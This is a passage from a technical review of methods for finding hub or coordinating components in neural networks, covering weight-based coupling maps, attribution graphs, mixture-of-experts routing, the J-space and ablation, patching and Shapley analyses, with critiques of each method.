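
Analysts usually estimate a rank's margin of error by bootstrapping. They draw a new set of trials at random from the original set, allowing repeats, then refit the links and rank the modules again. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, they can report the range of ranks that each module usually occupies and how often it was in the top few. The draws should use whole independent units, such as complete texts. Drawing single tokens would make the ranks look too stable, because neighbouring tokens share much of their context.

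Measuring effects on too few inputs can produce many false links. The exhaustive Geneformer study used only 20 cells per feature, compared with 200 in the first study. If the changes in a later feature were roughly normally distributed with no preferred direction, their average over 20 cells would still exceed half a standard deviation about 4% of the time. Each ablated feature had up to 13,824 possible targets, so chance could produce around 500 false links per feature. The rule about consistent direction would remove about half of these, and the true number may be lower still, since many later features may not change at all. Chance could not explain the top feature's 2,138 links, but it could account for much of the median of 284, so differences in rank between typical features may mean little.

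Noise also inflates the scores of the top-ranked modules. If 360 modules were equally good hubs and their scores differed only through normally distributed noise, the highest score would still be about 2.9 standard deviations above the average. The analyst should therefore choose the hubs using one set of trials and report their scores from another.

Resampling cannot reveal errors that affect every sample in the same way. In the constructed network, R and D would tie on fitted links in every repetition, so D would appear to be a hub with no uncertainty. It helps to repeat the ranking with other measures, thresholds, divisions and random starting points for training, and to report the full range of ranks. On the participation coefficient, for example, H ranks first on both true and fitted links, while D moves from joint last on true links to joint second on fitted links.

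## Tracing routes between the components of a transformer

A hub ranking depends on the links between components. In a transformer, an analyst can calculate many of these links from the weights instead of estimating them from activity, because all the components exchange information through one running sum, called the residual stream.

### The residual stream

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, or vector, for each token's position in the text. The vector starts as the token's embedding, a fixed list that stands for that token, plus in some models a second list that encodes the position. Each attention head and feed-forward block then computes a vector from the running total and adds it back. At position i, the total that a layer receives is

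xᵢ = emb(tᵢ) + pos(i) + Σ_c Δ_c(i)

where tᵢ is the token, Δ_c(i) is the vector that component c added at that position, and the sum covers all the components in earlier layers. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a score for every possible next token.

Each unit in a feed-forward block takes a weighted sum of the stream, applies a function to it, and adds a fixed direction, scaled by the result, to the stream. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query for the current position and a key for every position up to and including that one, and it gives more weight to positions whose keys better match the query. It then adds to the stream a weighted average of the values, which hold the information it copies from those positions. The matrix W_QK determines where a head attends, and W_OV determines what it copies.

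This design makes it harder to say which components are linked. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later component cancels it, so any component can directly affect any later one. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so there are possible routes between 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers. The list of possible routes reflects only the order of the layers, so the analyst also needs to know how strong each route is.

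The strength of a link between two components, however, is easier to find. Multiplying the matrix through which one component writes to the residual stream by the matrix through which another reads from it gives the linear map between them, without any trials or regression. This method does not link two components just because a third drives both.

Like the shared centre in Hafner and colleagues' networks, the residual stream only stores what the components add, so it is a poor candidate for the coordinating module.

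### Links read from the weights

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scored every possible link between components in seven language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The score is a coupling coefficient:

C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ ‖W‖)

W is the matrix through which the earlier component writes, R is the matrix through which the later one reads, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. C is 0 if the later component reads none of the directions the earlier one writes to, and 1 if both use the same single direction. If the directions were random, C² would average exactly 1/d, where d is the number of entries in the stream vector. GPT-2 small has d = 768, so random directions would give a C of about 0.036.

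A pair of heads needs three tests, because the earlier head can affect the later head's queries, keys or values. In these products, the first matrix belongs to the later head and the second to the earlier one:

| Channel | Product | What the earlier head can change | GPT-2 pairs above / below chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | W_QKᵀ W_OV | what the later head looks for | 61% / 27% |
| Key | W_QK W_OV | which positions match | 55% / 34% |
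| Value | W_OV W_OV | what the later head copies | 25% / 65% |

The last column counts pairs at least two standard deviations from chance. Pairs below chance use directions that are closer to right angles than random directions are. It is not known why most value channels are like this. The pattern comes from training, since only 2–3% of pairs in newly initialised models were this far from chance on either side. In two Pythia models, whose developers released copies saved during training, couplings above chance appeared within the first thousand steps, and those below chance appeared only later.

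Nearly half of the candidate links in GPT-2 would pass a cut-off based on chance, which makes it a poor criterion. Wang instead compared each candidate with others in the same channel and the same number of layers apart, and kept those far above the typical value, at a false discovery rate of 5%. This left 1,051 of 28,512 candidates, or 3.7%. A link therefore means that a coupling is unusually strong for its channel and layer distance. If every pair at some distance were strongly coupled, none would stand out and the graph would have no links between them.

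Heads in layers 0 and 1 mostly send links, while those in the middle and later layers mostly receive them. This is partly due to position, since a head in layer 0 can send links to 132 later heads and a head in layer 11 can send none. Louvain clustering divided the graph into five communities, which were stable across ten random starts. Each community covered at least eight of the twelve layers, so treating each layer as a module would have split every community.

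Wang's map also recovered a known circuit, in which induction heads continue repeated text. If "Mary Smith" appeared earlier and the current token is "Mary", they copy "Smith". They rely on an earlier head that records the token before each position. An induction head uses this record in its keys to find the position that followed the earlier "Mary". One such previous-token head, in layer 4, had the strongest key channel into each of GPT-2's five induction heads, which were all in the same community of 30 heads. A random set of 30 heads would include all five about once in 3,400 draws.

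Wang then replaced the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages and gave the model random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. Normally, the model predicts the copy much better than the original. The ablation removed 94.7% of this advantage, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. Ablating only the five induction heads removed 60.8%, so the rest of the community contributes too, even though its members had little effect individually. This is strong evidence that the community boundary is meaningful. But Wang ablated only this community, because its function was already known, and it is still unclear what the other four communities do.

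The map describes what the weights allow, not what happens on a particular text. Some evidence suggests the two are related. In GPT-2, pairs of feed-forward units with closely aligned weights had a median absolute correlation of 0.31 on natural text, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. However, multiplying either matrix by a constant leaves C unchanged, so a head that adds almost nothing to the stream can score as high as one that adds a great deal. C can also be higher for a dead end. Suppose R and S in the constructed network write r and s along two separate directions of a shared stream. R's coupling is 1 with the dead end D, which reads only r, but 0.71 with H, which also reads s.

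Wang also used the coefficients to find two directions of the stream that many heads share and that carry position more than content. Deleting them removed 82–96% of the copying advantage in six models. This is weaker evidence than the community ablation, because the deletion also damaged other abilities. In the three Pythia models, it raised the loss on ordinary text by 8.1 to 9.7 nats. Guessing uniformly among about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of about 10.8 nats, so these models had lost most of their ability to predict text. The deletion was more selective in GPT-2 small, where the loss rose by 1.6 nats, but that increase still makes the correct token about five times less likely on average.

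### Routes on a particular input

The weights are the same for every text, so finding the route that a model uses on one text requires its activity. Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, traced such routes backwards from the prediction:

1. Start with the final stream vector at the last position.
2. Split it into the vectors that add up to it, which are the stream before the block and whatever the block added. For attention, treat each head's contribution from each position as a separate vector.
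3. Score each vector's importance to the total, and keep those above a threshold.
4. Repeat from every point that the remaining vectors came from, until the routes reach the input.

The importance of a vector z to a total y depends on how close the two are:

proximity(z, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖z − y‖₁, 0)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. Each component's importance score is its proximity divided by the sum of all the proximities. Suppose one component contributes 3 and another contributes −1, so that y is 2. The first has a proximity of 2 − 1 = 1. The second has a proximity of 0, and therefore an importance score of 0, although it reduced the total from 3 to 2. The method can therefore miss components that work by suppressing others.

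Ferrando and Voita tested the method on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Earlier researchers had used activation patching to identify the attention heads involved. The routes it found consisted largely of those heads, but also included several that were just as active on contrasting sentences with three different names. Comparing the two kinds of sentence removed these general-purpose heads. The method took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for an automated search by patching.

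Feed-forward blocks scored higher than heads, as expected, since the method splits attention into heads but leaves each feed-forward block whole. A more serious limitation is that each score measures a vector's share of the whole stream, not how much of that vector the next component uses. The route can therefore include a large vector that the next head does not use and omit a small one that it depends on.

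### Attribution graphs over learned features

Attribution graphs avoid this problem by measuring the effect of one part of the model on another, and they use learned features instead of whole blocks. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate them using features that are easier to interpret. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* builds these graphs by computing the direct effect of each active feature and input token on every other feature and on the output scores. Error nodes in the graphs represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce.

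Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, define the link from feature i to feature j as

Aᵢ→ⱼ = fᵢ · ∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ

where f is a feature's activity. This is the Jacobian multiplied by the source's current value. In the constructed network, the link from R to O through H is r·s/2, and so is the link from S to O. They add up to the response on every trial, and D has no link to O. Attribution thus finds the routes that a linear map from R and S to O missed completely.

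Willison's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a companion paper that applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. According to Neuronpedia, researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind, have since replicated and extended the work.

It is hard to give a single figure for how much the graphs leave unexplained. Knowledge Atlas, a set of notes on Anthropic's papers, reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about 25% of prompts, but this figure is second-hand and depends on what the researchers found satisfying. Uddin and colleagues, who applied the approach to models with up to 70 billion parameters, report that 15–20% of the variance in activity remained unexplained. Their circuits for modular arithmetic contained between 49 and 347 features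 and kept 91% of the full model's performance. The share of variance left unexplained need not match the share of performance lost. Uddin and colleagues also acknowledge that using ablation to validate the circuits is somewhat circular.

The graphs can miss a coordinating module. In a summary of the Anthropic paper in *Paper of the Day*, rakaar explains that the method freezes each head's attention weights at the values they had on the prompt, which makes the effects of features on one another linear. It can therefore trace what a head copied but not why the head attended there. Suppose a head copies one stimulus when the rule r is +1 and another when r is −1. With the attention weights fixed, the head's output depends only on the stimulus it copied, so the graph has no link from the rule to that output, even though the rule determined which stimulus was copied. Ferrando and Voita also treat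 attention weights as constants, so their method has the same weakness.

### Links from correlated head activity

Another approach applies functional connectivity to attention heads. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Looking Inside LLMs*, recorded each head's queries while a model answered a set of questions and averaged them over each answer. They then measured how closely the averages for each pair of heads varied together across questions, and kept the strongest pairs as links. To describe the resulting graph, they used a small-world index:

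SWI = (clustering / random clustering) × (efficiency / random efficiency)

Clustering measures how often two neighbours of a head are also linked to each other. Efficiency is the average of 1/distance over all pairs of heads, where distance is the number of links on the shortest path. The random values come from graphs in which each head keeps its number of links but gets different partners. A high index means the graph has tightly linked groups with short paths between them.

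Models with a higher index did better on a reasoning benchmark. Both the index and performance generally rose during Pythia-6.9B's training. These correlations do not show that the small-world structure helps, because training may improve performance and change the graph for separate reasons.

A link is also weak evidence that two heads communicate. All the heads in a layer compute their queries from the same stream, so a link may mean only that two heads read similar information. Two heads in the same layer can have a link even though neither can send information to the other.

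Huang and colleagues measured the importance of each head in Llama-3.2-3B by how sensitive the model's loss was to scaling the head's output. Among the most important quarter of heads, 89.3% had a participation coefficient at or below the median, compared with 36.9% of the rest. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the most important heads were connector hubs like those proposed for the brain. However, under the formula Huang and colleagues give, a head with no links scores 1, the maximum, so some of the difference may be between heads with links and heads without any.

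*Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* ranks heads by a pairwise synergy measure similar to Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues'. It classifies a head as composition-oriented if the pairs it belongs to carry more synergistic than redundant information about their own future, and as preservation-oriented if they carry more redundant information. In Qwen3-8B-Base, the composition-oriented heads were mostly in the middle layers. In Gemma3-12B-IT, ablating composition-oriented heads first reduced accuracy the most, ablating preservation-oriented heads first reduced it the least, and random ablation fell in between.

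The ranking has the weaknesses already described for synergy, and it rests on the model's answers to just ten mathematics questions.

The same study includes a more direct test of links between layers, which takes advantage of the running sum. To measure how much a later layer l uses the contribution of an earlier layer s, it subtracts that contribution from l's input and recomputes only layer l:

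c_s = hₛ₊₁ − hₛ

new input to layer l = hₗ − c_s

The strength of the link from layer s to layer l is the change in what l adds to the residual stream, relative to what it normally adds, when s's contribution is removed from l's input. This isolates the direct route, because the layers between s and l still receive the contribution. Removing the contributions of middle layers had the largest effects. But removing a larger vector will usually cause a larger change, so the comparison would be more convincing if it accounted for the size of each layer's contribution.

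### Routers and driver experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, engineers have already built in a component that directs information. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, give the output of a layer with N experts as

y = Σᵢ gᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where x is the input for one token, Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, and gᵢ is the weight that the router assigns to it. The weight is zero for all but a few experts. The router thus fits part of the definition of a coordinating module, but its reach is narrow. It chooses only among the experts in its own layer, and makes a separate choice for each token.

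Whether these choices coordinate a task depends on what the experts do. Herbst and colleagues used language models to label hundreds of experts and concluded that experts specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX, rather than in broad subjects or particular tokens. A router that chooses among such experts selects an operation for one token, which is much less than organising a whole task. How often the router selects an expert is also a poor measure of that expert's influence, because a selected expert may add almost nothing to the stream.

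Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, ranked experts by their influence instead. They changed the router's scores for an expert by a fixed amount and measured how far the model's predictions shifted:

CE(eᵢ) = D_KL(P ‖ Qᵢ)

P is the original distribution over outputs, Qᵢ is the distribution after the change, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two are identical. Hu and colleagues use the term "driver experts" for the experts with the largest effects. They separately identified domain experts, which the router selects often and confidently for one kind of material. Routing to driver experts peaked around the middle layers in all three models they studied.

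They then reduced the routing weights of each group. The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell on grade-school mathematics and on MMLU, a test of knowledge and reasoning across 57 subjects.

| Model | Mathematics: driver | Mathematics: domain | MMLU: driver | MMLU: domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 4.9 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 8.8 | 3.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-MoE | 6.1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |

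The causal ranking clearly finds experts that matter for mathematics, but on MMLU the domain experts mattered more in two of the three models. Increasing the weights is less informative because the reported accuracies on mathematics are identical to four decimal places for driver and domain experts in every model. Either the two groups were effectively the same or the results contain an error.

Even a reliable driver ranking would not identify a coordinator. Hu and colleagues note that the experts with the highest routing weights dominate the output, so a high score may partly reflect an expert's routing weight. Comparing drivers with other experts that receive similar weights would help show how much of the score comes from weight. The ranking also leaves out the router, which chooses the experts that receive information.

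### The J-space

Coordination might also depend on a shared format instead of a particular component. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) looked for such a format in Anthropic's Claude models. The idea comes from global workspace theory, which proposes that the brain makes selected information available to many specialised processes at once.

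To find it, they averaged the Jacobian from each layer to the final layer over many positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the stream at layer ℓ and position t. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix that converts the final stream into token scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Each vector measures how much a change at layer ℓ tends to make the model produce that token, then or later. The J-space is the set of stream vectors that are sums of positive multiples of a few of these token vectors.

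The J-space consists of combinations of only a few token vectors at a time. The cut-off for "a few" is somewhat arbitrary, and Gurnee and colleagues varied it. Without this restriction, the token vectors may span the whole residual stream, since there are more of them than the stream has dimensions. The J-space is therefore not a linear subspace. It is also not a module in the usual sense, since it has no weights or units of its own.

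The evidence that the J-space acts as a shared format comes from both weights and interventions. The token vectors aligned with the weights of more components than other vectors did, both for components that write to the residual stream and for those that read from it. The model could also use a single concept for many purposes. In an example from Anthropic's summary of the work, once "France" is active in the J-space, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Suppressing the J-space left the model fluent but impaired its more complex reasoning. The J-space therefore seems to matter for some tasks that combine information, but the model can do most of its other work without it.

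However, averaging can hide influence, as it hid R's influence on O in the constructed network. The method could miss a signal that controls how the model uses other information unless that signal also makes some word more likely on average. Gurnee and colleagues state that their method captures the workspace only approximately and, apart from some extensions, covers only concepts that correspond to single tokens.

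The comparison with the brain is also incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the model has no clearly separate input processors and information passes through it once instead of circulating. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss the result. Their commentary is not fully independent, because they exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers while the report was still changing, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, which helps show that the method works elsewhere but does not test the broader claims.

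### Where the methods disagree

These methods often give different answers because they count different things as links.

| Method | What counts as a link | Has a direction | Specific to one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication map | unusually close alignment between write and read weights | yes | no |
| Information flow routes | a vector that makes up a large part of the stream | yes | yes |
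| Attribution graphs | a direct effect of one feature on another, with attention fixed | yes | yes |
| Head similarity | queries that vary together across questions | no | no |
| Composition scores | synergistic information about two heads' future output lengths | no | no |

The methods disagree about the head that copies one of two stimuli. The communication map can include the link from the rule to this head, because it tests the query channel separately. An attribution graph omits that link but includes the one from the stimulus the head copied, so it is not enough on its own for finding a module that directs information. Head similarity may link the rule's source to the copying head if their queries vary together, but it would also link two heads that merely follow the same rule.

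The methods also highlight components at different depths. The communication map finds its main broadcasters in the first two layers of GPT-2, whereas composition-oriented heads, driver experts and the J-space are most prominent in the middle layers of larger models. These results are compatible if early heads supply information that middle layers combine. The agreement on the middle layers is encouraging because the measures differ so much, but it may partly be an effect of depth. A middle layer can draw on many earlier components and affect many later ones, so almost any change there has a good chance of mattering. Comparing modules at the same depth, as Wang did with random sets of heads, removes the middle layers' advantage.

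## Testing a candidate hub by intervention

A hub ranking suggests which modules matter to a task, even if it compares only modules at the same depth. To test this, the analyst replaces a module's activity and measures the effect on the response. How the result should be interpreted depends on the replacement.

| Intervention | What the analyst does | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | sets the module's activity to zero | Can the network do the task with no output from this module? |
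| Mean ablation | sets it to its average over trials | Does it matter that the activity varies? |
| Resampled ablation | uses the module's activity from a random other trial | Does the activity have to match the current input? |
| Activation patching | copies in the module's activity from a run on a chosen input | Does the module carry the difference between the two inputs to the response? |
| Path patching | does the same, but only along one link | Does the difference travel along this link? |
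| Shapley analysis | ablates many combinations of modules | How much does the module contribute on average, when others may be missing too? |

### Choosing an ablation

The three ablations can disagree about the same module. In the constructed network, suppose the rule r is +1 on 90% of trials and the analyst ablates R:

| Ablation of R | Value that H receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 50% |
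| Mean | 0.8 | 90% |
| Resampled | +1 or −1, matching the real rule on 82% of trials | 82% |

Zero ablation leaves O at 0, so the network performs at chance. Mean ablation makes the network behave as if the rule were always +1, which it usually is. An analyst who used only mean ablation might conclude that R hardly matters. If both rules are equally frequent, all three ablations reduce accuracy to 50%.

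Zero ablation can exaggerate a module's role. Suppose another module has an activity of 3 on every trial, and O adds this to r·s and subtracts a fixed 3. The module carries no information because its activity never changes. But setting that activity to zero makes O negative on every trial, so accuracy falls to 50%. Mean ablation would have no effect, because the mean is also 3.

More than one kind of replacement is therefore worth trying. Han and colleagues got similar results from zero ablation, mean ablation and their main method, which used values from an altered version of the problem, so the separation they found between kinds of reasoning is less likely to depend on their choice of replacement.

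### Activation patching and path patching

Activation patching is easiest to interpret if the inputs to the two runs differ in only one variable. Suppose r is +1 in the first run and −1 in the second, and s is +1 in both. Copying R or H from the first run into the second changes the response from −1 to +1, but copying S or D has no effect.

Path patching limits the change to one receiving module. For example, R sends r to both H and D, and the response flips if only H receives the new value but not if only D does. In a transformer, the analyst replaces the sender's contribution to the receiver's input with the one from the other run and leaves the components in between unchanged.

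### Shapley values

The effects of single ablations do not add up to the network's performance. Removing any one of R, S or H eliminates all of the performance above chance, so together they seem to account for 300% of it. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide the performance into shares that add up to 100%.

The analyst starts with every module ablated, restores them one at a time, and records how much each one improves performance when it returns. A module's Shapley value is its average improvement over all possible orders:

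φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))]

Here n is the number of modules, π is one of the n! orders, Pᵢ(π) is the set of modules restored before module i, and v is the network's performance with only the listed modules intact.

In the constructed network, let v be the share of performance above chance, with O always intact. The network beats chance only if R, S and H are all present, so whichever of them is restored last gets all the credit. Each is last of the three in a third of the orders, so each gets a third of the credit on average. D gets none because it never improves performance.

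| Module | Accuracy after ablation | Shapley value | Patch from a run where only r differs | Patch from a run where only s differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | 50% | 1/3 | response flips | no change |
| S | 50% | 1/3 | no change | response flips |
| H | 50% | 1/3 | response flips | response flips |
| D | 100% | 0 | no change | no change |

Ablation shows that D is a false hub, which fitted maps and transfer scores could not do. But it does not distinguish H from R and S, the modules that supply its input. Shapley values cannot distinguish them either, because modules that contribute equally to every combination always receive equal values. The analyst needs other evidence, such as the weights, which show that H receives input from both R and S. Patching one variable at a time also works, because only H transmits changes in both variables.

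This still does not prove that H combines the variables, because patching the whole module would give the same results if H only copied r and s and O multiplied them. Patching one direction of H's activity can distinguish the two cases. In the network as designed, replacing only the r direction has no effect, because O reads only the r·s direction. If H only copied the variables, the same replacement would flip the response.

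### An early test of hub units

Chien, Zhang and Honey (2020), in *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models*, used ablation to test hubs in an LSTM, a recurrent network whose gates control how much each unit keeps from the past and how much new input it takes in. They took the 258 strongest weights from units to gates in the upper layer and looked for a densely connected core by repeatedly discarding units with fewer than k links until every remaining unit had at least k links to the others. The densest core had k = 5, and they tentatively called its units "controllers".

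The researchers compared the controllers with "integrator" units, which stayed sensitive to earlier words the longest and had typical patterns of outgoing weights. Relative to ablating the same number of random units from the same layer, ablating nine controllers impaired word prediction throughout the sentence, while ablating ten integrators impaired it only for the final words, where the researchers expected context to matter most.

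The different effects are good evidence that the two groups have different roles, but they are not evidence that the controllers control other units, because removing any source of widely needed information could impair prediction throughout a sentence. Patching the controllers and measuring the other units' gates would test this more directly. Chien and colleagues did not find the same relationship between a unit's memory and its connections in a smaller LSTM or in another type of recurrent network.

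### Does measured flow predict the effect of pruning?

*Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, published in 2021, compared measured information flow with the effect of pruning, which means weakening or deleting connections. Venkatesh and colleagues adapted their earlier definition of flow about a message M to give each unit V a size:

F_M(V) = max I(M; X_V | X_others)

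X_V is the unit's activity, and the maximum is over all sets of other units in the same layer. The flow on a connection E is then

F_M(E) = |w_E| · F_M(V)

where w_E is its weight. This reduces the score of a connection with a tiny weight, even if the unit behind it holds the whole message. The researchers acknowledge that the weighting is heuristic. Doubling a unit's activity and halving its outgoing weights would leave the network's output unchanged but halve the measured flow.

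The amount of information flowing through a module does not determine how large an effect intervening on it has. A dead end like D can have high flow without having a large effect. If s is always +1 in the constructed network, S carries no information about the rule, but setting S to zero still stops the response from depending on the rule.

To see how often the measure works in practice, the researchers trained networks on biased data. One message was the correct label, and the other was a protected attribute, such as a person's sex, that the output should not reveal. In a synthetic dataset, the attribute affected two of the three input features. The Adult dataset came from the 1994 US census, and the task was to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The researchers selected records so that two thirds of the men and one third of the women earned above that amount. They also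 used handwritten digits.

They trained 100 networks for each setup, deleted one connection at a time, and measured the change in accuracy and in how much the output revealed about the attribute. The table gives the correlation between flow and change for each layer of connections, starting from the input or, for the digits, after the first hidden layer. A negative value means that deleting connections with more flow tended to cause larger falls.

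| Data and network | Flow about the label, change in accuracy | Flow about the attribute, change in bias |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, one hidden layer | −0.35, −0.20 | −0.47, −0.03 |
| Adult, one hidden layer | −0.77, −0.11 | −0.52, −0.18 |
| Adult, two hidden layers | −0.57, −0.51, −0.04 | −0.62, −0.48, −0.10 |
| Digits, five hidden layers | −0.12, −0.19, −0.11, −0.02, +0.03 | −0.04, −0.09, −0.04, +0.03, +0.12 |

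Flow predicted the effects of cutting connections moderately well in the early layers of the small networks, but poorly in the last layer. The researchers suggest this is because two output units represent the same yes-or-no answer, so losing a connection to one of them matters less. In the digit network, flow predicted almost nothing about the effects of cutting single connections. That network's hidden layers had only six units each, so the result is not encouraging for larger models. Weight size may explain part of the correlation in the small networks, since deleting a larger weight usually has a larger effect. Comparing predictions from flow with predictions from weight alone would show how much the information measure adds.

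The researchers also pruned gradually, starting with the connections or units that had the most flow about the attribute relative to the label. In the synthetic data, this reduced bias by almost 10 percentage points and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. In the small Adult network, pruning by flow gave a better trade-off between bias and accuracy than random pruning, and pruning in the opposite order gave a worse one. Flow therefore helped to choose targets in this network, but it was far from a substitute for intervening.

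### Shapley values for 256 experts

In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) calculated Shapley values by ablating combinations of neurons, image filters and experts. When they trained digit-recognition networks with a penalty on large weights, a few hidden neurons became important for many digits. Removing the top 40 of 200 neurons reduced these networks to chance, while networks trained without the penalty still had 50% accuracy. In networks trained without the penalty and with up to 50 hidden neurons, a neuron's average weight had almost no correlation with its Shapley value, so ranking hubs by weight strength could be nearly useless in such networks.

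The researchers then applied the method to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight experts in each of its 32 layers. The nine tasks involved arithmetic with large numbers, identifying five languages, and naming capital cities. The 256 experts can be ordered in far too many ways to test them all, so the researchers sampled 1,000 orders. This still took almost nine days on one graphics processor.

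One expert near the start of the model was important for all three kinds of task. Removing it lowered average accuracy by 16% from 87.8%, while removing the other seven experts in its layer had little effect. The same experts tended to matter for every task in the first six layers, but in later layers the important experts differed between kinds of task.

The researchers also ranked experts by their contribution to the arithmetic tasks, and the ranking generalised to a separate set of school mathematics problems, on which the intact model scored about 65%. Removing the 70 lowest-ranked experts reduced accuracy on these problems by 14%, about as much as removing one highly ranked expert. Removing the top 40 reduced accuracy to zero.

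The dominant expert may not coordinate anything. An expert that everything depends on might combine information, or it might supply a nearly constant signal that later layers need, like the module with an activity of 3. Dixit and colleagues removed the expert's contribution completely, so their result does not distinguish between these possibilities. Mean ablation and patching would help distinguish them. Dixit and colleagues note that Shapley values identify what a unit contributes but not how.

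Some scores called Shapley values do not involve ablation. *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads* (Bouchaffra, 2026) scores each attention head by how much its most-attended position varies, plus half the information it shares with each other head in its layer. Removing the lowest-scoring 20% of heads from GPT-2 raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 28.4 to 33.4, while removing 20% at random raised it to about 38.0. With fewer heads removed, random removal sometimes raised perplexity less.

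The score is a poor test for a false hub because copying raises it. When the modules are R, S, H and D, D and R each score 2 bits and S scores 1.5. The score also seems to contain a sign error. Under Bouchaffra's own general formula, the term for a pair of heads should be minus the information they share, so copying would lower the score.

### Language units and contrast localizers

Neuroscientists often identify a brain region's function with a contrast localizer, which selects areas that respond more strongly in one condition than in a matched control. Two 2025 studies applied this method to language models and reached different conclusions about how well it works.

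In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) selected units that were more active for sentences than for strings of non-words. They tested ten models on three sets of language tasks. Ablating 0.125% of the units lowered performance by 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for equal numbers of random units. After the researchers removed 1%, five models that normally completed "The quick brown fox" correctly produced nonsense. When they removed random units instead, four of the five still wrote that the fox jumps over the lazy dog, and the fifth changed the dog to a lamb.

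The researchers also selected units that responded more to hard arithmetic than to easy arithmetic, and units that responded more to stories about false beliefs than to stories about outdated photographs. They report specialised units for mathematics in only three of the ten models and for reasoning about beliefs in only four.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, tested these two contrasts on 11 language models and five models that also process images. They set the top 1% of units to zero and compared the result with zeroing the bottom 1% and 15 random selections. Zeroing the top units did not reduce performance significantly more than the controls did on any of the six benchmarks. On one mathematics benchmark, zeroing the bottom units reduced performance significantly more than zeroing the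 top or random ones. Zeroing units selected for arithmetic also impaired reasoning about beliefs more than zeroing units selected for beliefs did.

The studies disagree about whether the method finds units for mathematics and beliefs. They do not conflict about language, because Jamaa and colleagues did not test language units. Part of the disagreement could be due to the analysis, since a method that works in three or four models out of ten may well produce no significant average effect. The scoring also differed. AlKhamissi and colleagues checked which answer the model gave the highest probability, while Jamaa and colleagues had the model write an answer. A damaged model may fail to write an answer even if it still gives the right one the highest probability.

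These differences don't explain why the arithmetic units mattered more for beliefs. A more likely explanation is that a contrast finds units whose activity differs between two conditions, even if the model doesn't use that difference. Han and colleagues instead selected units by their estimated effect on the answer, and they separated the kinds of reasoning. Model size probably isn't the reason, because Jamaa and colleagues' models had up to 90 billion parameters.

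Removing the bottom units hurt performance, so they were probably active on the benchmark. Setting a unit to zero should do little if its activity is already near zero. If "lowest" meant most negative, some of these units may have responded strongly to the control condition, which would make them a poor control.

Researchers also disagree about how selective language units are. AlKhamissi and colleagues state that a model without these units cannot understand its input, and so cannot do any task presented in words. But in Han and colleagues' experiments, models that lost the top units for a language task made grammatical errors while largely keeping their reasoning abilities. The results may differ because Han and colleagues ablated units inside feed-forward blocks, while AlKhamissi and colleagues ablated units in the output of whole layers. Units in a layer's output are entries in the residual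 stream, so ablating one removes what every earlier component has written there.

### Compensation, redundancy and unusual activity

A network can compensate for a missing module without retraining, because later modules respond to the change in their input. Suppose the constructed network has a backup module, K, that sends r·s to O only when all four H units are off. Normally K is inactive and H alone produces the response. Setting H to zero switches K on, so the response remains correct and H looks unnecessary. Mean ablation instead sets each H unit to ¼, so K stays inactive and O falls to 0. Removing H's signal from O's input while holding K at its normal activity also measures H's direct contribution.

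Compensation can also change the response in a way that the score doesn't measure. Dixit and colleagues removed groups of filters from a network that generates faces. Without the filters for teeth, it produced realistic faces with closed-lip smiles, so the effect might not have shown up in a score for realism alone. Venkatesh and colleagues pruned the connections that carried the most information about the label relative to the attribute. In the synthetic data, accuracy held steady at first but bias increased, probably because the output now relied more on the biased features.

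Redundancy hides a hub even if no other module changes. If the constructed network had two identical copies of H, each able to produce the response alone, removing either copy would leave accuracy at 100%. The copies would still have nonzero Shapley values, because some combinations leave out one of them, but each would get only 1/12, while R and S would get 5/12 each. Together the copies would get 1/6, half of what the single H received for the same job. An analyst could easily dismiss a duplicated coordinator because of these low values. Treating the copies as one module restores the value of 1/3.

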